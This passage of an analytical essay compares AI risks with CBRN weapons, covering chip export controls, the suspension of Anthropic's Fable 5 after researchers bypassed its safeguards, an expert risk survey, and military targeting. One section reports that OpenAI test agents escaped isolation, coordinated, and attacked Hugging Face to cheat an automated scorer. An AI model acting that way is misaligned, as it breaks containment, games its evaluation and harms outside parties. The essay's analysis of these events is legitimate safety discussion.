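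Smuggling is the route that most resembles nuclear proliferation, and the evidence suggests that chips are much harder to track than plutonium. The US Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore, over possible smuggling, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026), which adds that nobody has accused Nvidia of smuggling. According to NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?*, the news site The Information reported that a network tied to a former Megaspeed executive helped move at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, and Bloomberg reported that Nvidia understated its sales to Megaspeed by about 50,000 chips in its count for the US government. These are allegations, and Megaspeed says it takes its duty to comply with US export law "extremely seriously", according to the Associated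 Press's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026).

There is other evidence of leaks. Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese documents and found projects worth over $3 billion that depended on restricted Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. That sum includes buildings and power supplies, so the chips alone cost less.

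Records of nuclear material also have gaps. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that 206 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at its Tokai reprocessing plant, enough for about 25 bombs by the inspectors' measure, though officials later explained most of the discrepancy. But inspectors were at Tokai to ask about it, and no comparable inspectors check the records for most exported chips.

The American government has also been less consistent about chips than about uranium. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to Chinese buyers if the government received 25%, according to Voice of America. Then in November 2026 the government tightened the rules on renting chips. A Chinese company that can't buy restricted chips may still be able to use them over the internet in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. The new rule is meant to close this loophole, according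 to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026), which runs the export controls. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Under the rule, suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre abroad that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. That is far fewer than a leading developer would use. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years on 750 chips and about two months on 50,000. But 750 chips could run around a hundred copies of the trillion-weight model described above, which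 may matter more to an attacker than training a new model.

The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts whether the bureau has the legal power to impose all of this, because the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its rules and Congress hasn't passed a bill that would have clarified the point.

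None of these measures prevents independent development. Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to be able to match the leading chipmakers eventually, and point out that better algorithms can partly make up for worse chips.

### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to two finished models rather than to the chips behind them. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of such controls on a particular frontier model.

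Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of vetted partners for defensive computer security work. On the afternoon of 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

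The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

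National Law Review reports that a US official confirmed the order, and Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the end of the controls. But the explanation of why the government acted and the finding that the flaw was minor come mostly from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in both. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

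If Anthropic's tests are right, the order kept very little from anyone, since a foreign hacker could get the same help from a model that no American order can recall. But a government that has just received such a report can't be sure the bypass is narrow, and Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably one day find a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. A short suspension is therefore a defensible precaution. However, nationality is a poor way to decide who is dangerous, and the order also took Mythos 5 away from the people who were using it to fix security flaws.

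The suspension was possible only because Anthropic had kept the weights. Users had access to a service, which the company could turn off in an evening and back on 19 days later. No government could have done the same with an open-weight model. The controls on Fable 5 were therefore more like suspending a licence than intercepting a shipment of uranium.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

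### Slowing the spread or preparing for it

One argument for restricting access to a model is that a developer can loosen restrictions later but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Users of an open-weight model can also retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor for misuse or shut down an account. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, keeping it out of circulation for even a few months would be valuable.

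Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, opposes making nonproliferation the main strategy. In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, she argues that the cost of reaching a given capability falls so fast that governments would have to control more and more hardware, and do so more intrusively, to keep it from spreading. She prefers to use what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its arrival almost everywhere. During that time, governments and companies can prepare for the capability's spread, for example by fixing software or improving the detection of outbreaks.

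Her argument is strong over the long run, given the figures on prices and computing. It is less reassuring where preparing a defence takes longer than the buffer lasts, because people are exposed for the difference. A restriction that lengthens the buffer shortens that exposure. A company can often repair a software flaw within weeks. The first COVID-19 vaccine to pass full trials took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to its first authorisation, in Britain, and vaccinating people took much longer. A four-month buffer may be enough to repair many software flaws, but it is very short for preparing biological defences.

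Restricting the spread of a capability and adapting to it compete less than they seem to. Restriction gives people more time to adapt, and the delay does more good if they use it. The two do compete for money and political attention, and a government that believes it has stopped a capability from spreading has less reason to prepare for it.

Supporters of open release argue that spreading AI is good in itself. A critic of Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in a 2024 essay that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep small-scale criminals in check. Open models also let defenders work without anyone's permission. The partners who lost access to Mythos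 5 in June could have kept using a model whose weights they had.

Zuckerberg's argument is strongest for attacks that defenders can block with more computing power, such as fraud or hacking. It is weaker for attacks that make people ill, because a hospital can't cure patients faster in proportion to its computing power. The point about concentrated power is harder to dismiss, because it applies to governments as well as companies, and restricting the best models to a small group would require everyone else to trust that group. Open weights only partly solve this, since the group would still own most of the chips.

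Developers can also stagger access, giving a model to defenders first and to the public later, with or without the weights. Anthropic did a version of this with Mythos 5. Staggering access uses the buffer without assuming that the capability will stay contained, but somebody has to choose the defenders. When the government began to relax its controls on Mythos 5, American organisations got the model back first, and Anthropic was still negotiating over its foreign partners' access when the controls ended.

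## Harms that the comparison leaves out

Export controls and staggered access keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them, but do much less about harms that involve no such person. An AI system might act against its own operators. Institutions might weaken slowly as people hand over more decisions to AI. A company or government might use AI to gain power that nobody can take back, or an army might use an ordinary commercial model to help choose its targets. Somebody who thinks of AI mainly as a route to a weapon can easily miss these harms.

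### How 272 experts compared the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The study had three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

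For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, according to how much harm they expected within five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this once for "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which both make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

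These were the five most severe risks under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% confidence interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks, including CBRN | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
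| Centralised power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, no risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%. These five were the three with figures above 10% in the last column, plus environmental harm and the combination of inequality and unemployment.

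This lends some support to worries about CBRN weapons, since weapons are near the top. But the category also covers malware and autonomous weapons, so 21% is not an estimate for CBRN weapons alone. It also overlaps with dangerous capabilities, and Saeri and colleagues say that an AI helping to make a biological weapon could plausibly belong in both. The other three risks in the table need neither a weapon nor an attacker. When the experts each chose their three greatest worries, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose it.

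The percentages need more caution than the ranking. The researchers found experts through their own database, nominations from colleagues, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications, and people who think AI is harmless are unlikely to have spent two years working on its risks. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or on a colleague's nomination, 163 completed the survey, and worried people may have been more willing to respond. Participants also rated only the risks they knew about, so the figure for environmental harm comes from about 34 people.

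The definition of catastrophe includes financial damage as well as deaths, which makes high estimates easier to reach. An expert who gave 20% might have been thinking of an expensive wave of hacking, not a million deaths. In pilot tests, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some existing harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. The 2022 forecasting tournament set its threshold at about 800 million deaths, and its forecasts for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of the gap between the two sets of estimates must come from their different definitions, but nobody can say how much.

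Combining the 18 figures would also be a mistake. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If the same few events caused most of the catastrophes, the chance could be little higher than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

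They argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many existing standards, citing American dam safety rules. But engineers can inspect a dam and study how others have failed, whereas the Delphi percentages are average beliefs about events that mostly have no precedent. These percentages are good evidence that specialists take a wide range of harms seriously, but much weaker evidence of how likely those harms are.

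### Concentrated power and nuclear winter

Centralised power fits the CBRN comparison badly because weapons control usually relies on governments and licensed companies to keep dangerous things from everyone else, and here the danger comes from those governments and companies. A developer would suffer along with everyone else if its model helped start a pandemic, but it might benefit greatly from concentrated power. For this reason, one expert in the Delphi study called centralised power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk".

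Saeri and colleagues also describe an argument that power could shift without anyone seizing it. Governments and employers need people's labour, thinking and consent, which is why strikes, boycotts and votes have some effect. If AI replaces much of the labour and thinking, these checks could weaken even if every company obeys the law. This is a forecast, with little evidence yet of how far the checks would weaken.

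CISAC, the Stanford centre that objects to comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack, proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison for harms of this kind. In a nuclear winter, smoke from a nuclear war causes famine even in countries that took no part in the war. Cold War planners at first paid most attention to blast and heat, and scientists published the first detailed calculations of nuclear winter only in 1983. CISAC thinks AI is already disrupting society through similar chains of effects. It says AI-powered disinformation creates distrust, social media algorithms increase polarisation and synthetic media weaken democratic engagement.

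Unlike a comparison with a bomb, this comparison reflects that the worst harm may come late, reach people far from its source and be very hard to predict. It also suggests different precautions. A country can prepare for crop failure by storing food, and might prepare for large numbers of fake videos by strengthening institutions that people trust.

However, preventing a nuclear war would also prevent the nuclear winter, while slow damage to institutions may come from millions of separate choices, with no single event to prevent. The links in CISAC's chain are also less certain than they sound. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranking algorithm in some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds with a chronological one for three months. They found no significant change in polarisation. Three months may be too short to detect slow damage, but the result is a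 reason not to treat the damage as established.

### The attack that nobody ordered

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is harder to fit into the comparison because it was a real attack with no human attacker. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of AI models that each carry out a task over many steps. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

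Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. One agent acted as coordinator and sent others hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

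The agents were trying to pass the test. Mistakes in the test made many of their tasks impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had broken into Hugging Face to look for answers. METR later concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had found a way to produce correct answers within about four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. But they expected the scorer to read their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, which was largely why they attacked Hugging Face. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

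Agents that joined the attack often recognised that it was outside their assigned task. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. ("Recognised" and "judged" describe the reasoning that the agents wrote down, which may not fully explain why they acted.)

The investigation had serious limits. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI commissioned it and restricted its scope. Three investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to the conclusions.

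Some evidence suggests the attack was not an isolated event. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI traced the behaviour behind it to May, more than two months earlier, and called it a failure of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend) as much as of security. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

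The comparison with CBRN weapons is still useful for judging how severe the attack was. No deaths from it have been reported, and it fell far short of the thresholds for catastrophe in laws and company policies. An investigator writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence nevertheless called it "a major warning shot". As with nuclear near misses, how alarming the attack is depends on how easily it could have been worse, and there isn't enough evidence on record to determine that.

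The comparison mostly fails as a description of how harm happens. The agents needed no materials beyond the computers they ran on, and there is no sign that they were trying to hurt anyone. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Neither controls on pathogens and uranium nor a check for malicious users would have made a difference.

The closest CBRN parallel to the Hugging Face incident is a laboratory accident, such as the escape of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979. In both cases an organisation was deliberately working with something dangerous, and its containment failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were operating with reduced safeguards. Outsiders had no right to inspect in either case, and METR could investigate OpenAI only because the company invited it.

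The comparison with a laboratory fails because AI systems can have agency, which here means the ability to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, with or without consciousness or malice. Anthrax spores only drift through gaps that somebody has left open, whereas AI agents can search for gaps and share what they find. A seal that is good enough for spores may therefore be inadequate against thousands of agents probing it at once. An AI developer has to keep intruders out, as the guards of a nuclear warhead do, but also has to stop the system itself from escaping.

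Agency also affects deterrence and secrecy. Threatening OpenAI with penalties could make it more careful, but there is no reason to expect the threat of prosecution to deter the agents as it might a human hacker. Human accomplices may reveal the plan or refuse to take part, but in this case well over half the agents that used the message board joined the attack, and their human supervisors didn't stop them in time.

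Still, 1,200 agents were at most 6% of those OpenAI had launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. They also depended on OpenAI's computers, and the attack subsided after many of their runs ended. An escaped pathogen doesn't depend on its laboratory. An AI system that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there would be much more like a pathogen, and harder to stop.

### Commercial models at war

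Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that attention to CBRN misuse has hidden a more immediate danger, the spread of commercial AI models into military surveillance and targeting. In their view, fear of CBRN weapons led governments to focus on how much computing goes into a model and who can download its weights, neither of which limits what an army does with a model it has bought.

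Khlaaf and her co-authors also worry about personal data. Commercial models learn from huge amounts of it, and an enemy state might use the models to identify or track people. No known method reliably removes this information from a finished model. Attackers can also manipulate commercial models or tamper with their training data, which would make any military system that relied on them less secure. The researchers therefore want developers to keep personal data out of training, and suggest that armies may need to separate their systems from commercial models entirely.

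In October 2024 their evidence about commercial models was mostly proposals and sales pitches. Their main examples of deadly errors were Israeli targeting systems such as Lavender, which they acknowledge were not general-purpose models.

Their warning about targeting has held up well. Anthropic's Claude became available on classified American networks through a partnership with Palantir, a data company, announced in November 2024. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). Maven Smart System has since used Claude as its language model. The system puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which forces could strike them. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that American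 forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck before.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Claude's contribution is unclear. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as one part of a much larger system, and other software detects objects in images. According to CSIS, language models let officers ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns and develop possible courses of action.

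On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) puts the dead at 157 or more, and Klare at over 170, most of them children. Klare writes that a preliminary military assessment found that American maps still showed the site as part of a military base, and that it had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably human error, not new technology, and Klare considers the role of AI unclear.

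Opinio Juris objects to asking only whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target, because the software is part of a larger system of data, procedures and people. This seems right, since software that works perfectly will still recommend the wrong building if the map is out of date, and a faster process leaves officers less time to notice. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that faulty algorithms can affect every step of choosing a target. For example, if a decision had five steps, each independently right 95% of the time, and nobody caught the mistakes, the result would be right about 77% of the time.

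The rest of the argument in *Mind the Gap* has less support. There is no public evidence that personal data in a commercial model has helped anyone choose a target, and Maven's known sources are mostly sensors and intelligence reports. Khlaaf and colleagues also say that protecting weights is futile because outsiders can reconstruct a model from its answers, but one of the studies they cite for this recovered only a single layer of a commercial model.

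Attention to CBRN weapons is also unlikely to be the reason military use was overlooked. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) fairly points out that AI laws tend to follow risks the companies had already chosen, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It adds that company tests reveal little about how officers use AI under pressure. But governments have their own reasons for leaving their armies out of such laws, and the EU's AI Act explicitly exempts military systems. Having thresholds for chemical and biological weapons also didn't stop Anthropic from insisting on limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, over which it lost its Pentagon contract.

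A model could pass every CBRN test and still help officers choose targets, which Anthropic's restrictions did not rule out. Most safeguards against misuse are meant to stop unauthorised people from getting dangerous help. In Maven, the user is an officer of an elected government who has permission to use the model, so the relevant protections are the laws of war and the time officers have to apply them.

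### The case for a short list

The best defence of concentrating on CBRN weapons is that nobody can work on everything. Saeri and colleagues cite guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that organisations with limited resources have to triage risks. An international standard on risk management advises ranking risks by their likelihood multiplied by their impact. By that measure, a rare disaster can deserve more effort than a common one. A 0.1% chance of a billion deaths amounts to a million expected deaths, a hundred times as many as a harm that is certain to kill 10,000. There is also a case for prioritising irreversible harms, because people can't learn from the first one and do better next time.

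A list that includes everything also does not help anyone set priorities. In the Delphi study, for example, 18 of the 24 risks passed the 10% mark, and the mean severity of the top five differed by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A developer with one testing team could not tell from these results where to start. It can test whether a model gives help with a pathogen, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model will concentrate power. Saeri and colleagues assign such problems to competition policy and labour protections, not to developers' safety teams.

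These are good reasons for a short list, but they don't show that it should contain only CBRN weapons. Permanent authoritarian rule or the loss of control of an AI system that resisted being switched off might be as hard to reverse as a pandemic. Some CBRN harms, such as those from the Goiânia accident, are fairly limited by comparison.

The Delphi study can't show which risks have the worst outcomes. Its top level of severity starts at a million deaths and includes human extinction, so a risk that could kill two million people may get the same score as one that could kill everybody. People who defend the narrow focus care most about this difference. The study also didn't assess which precautions would work, and a slightly smaller risk may deserve more money if people know how to reduce it.

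The defence is strongest for a company deciding whether to release a model, because the company needs a few questions it can answer beforehand. It is weaker for a government, which employs competition officials, election staff and military lawyers as well as biosecurity specialists. Asking the lawyers to check how officers use Maven would take few resources away from the people who study pathogens.
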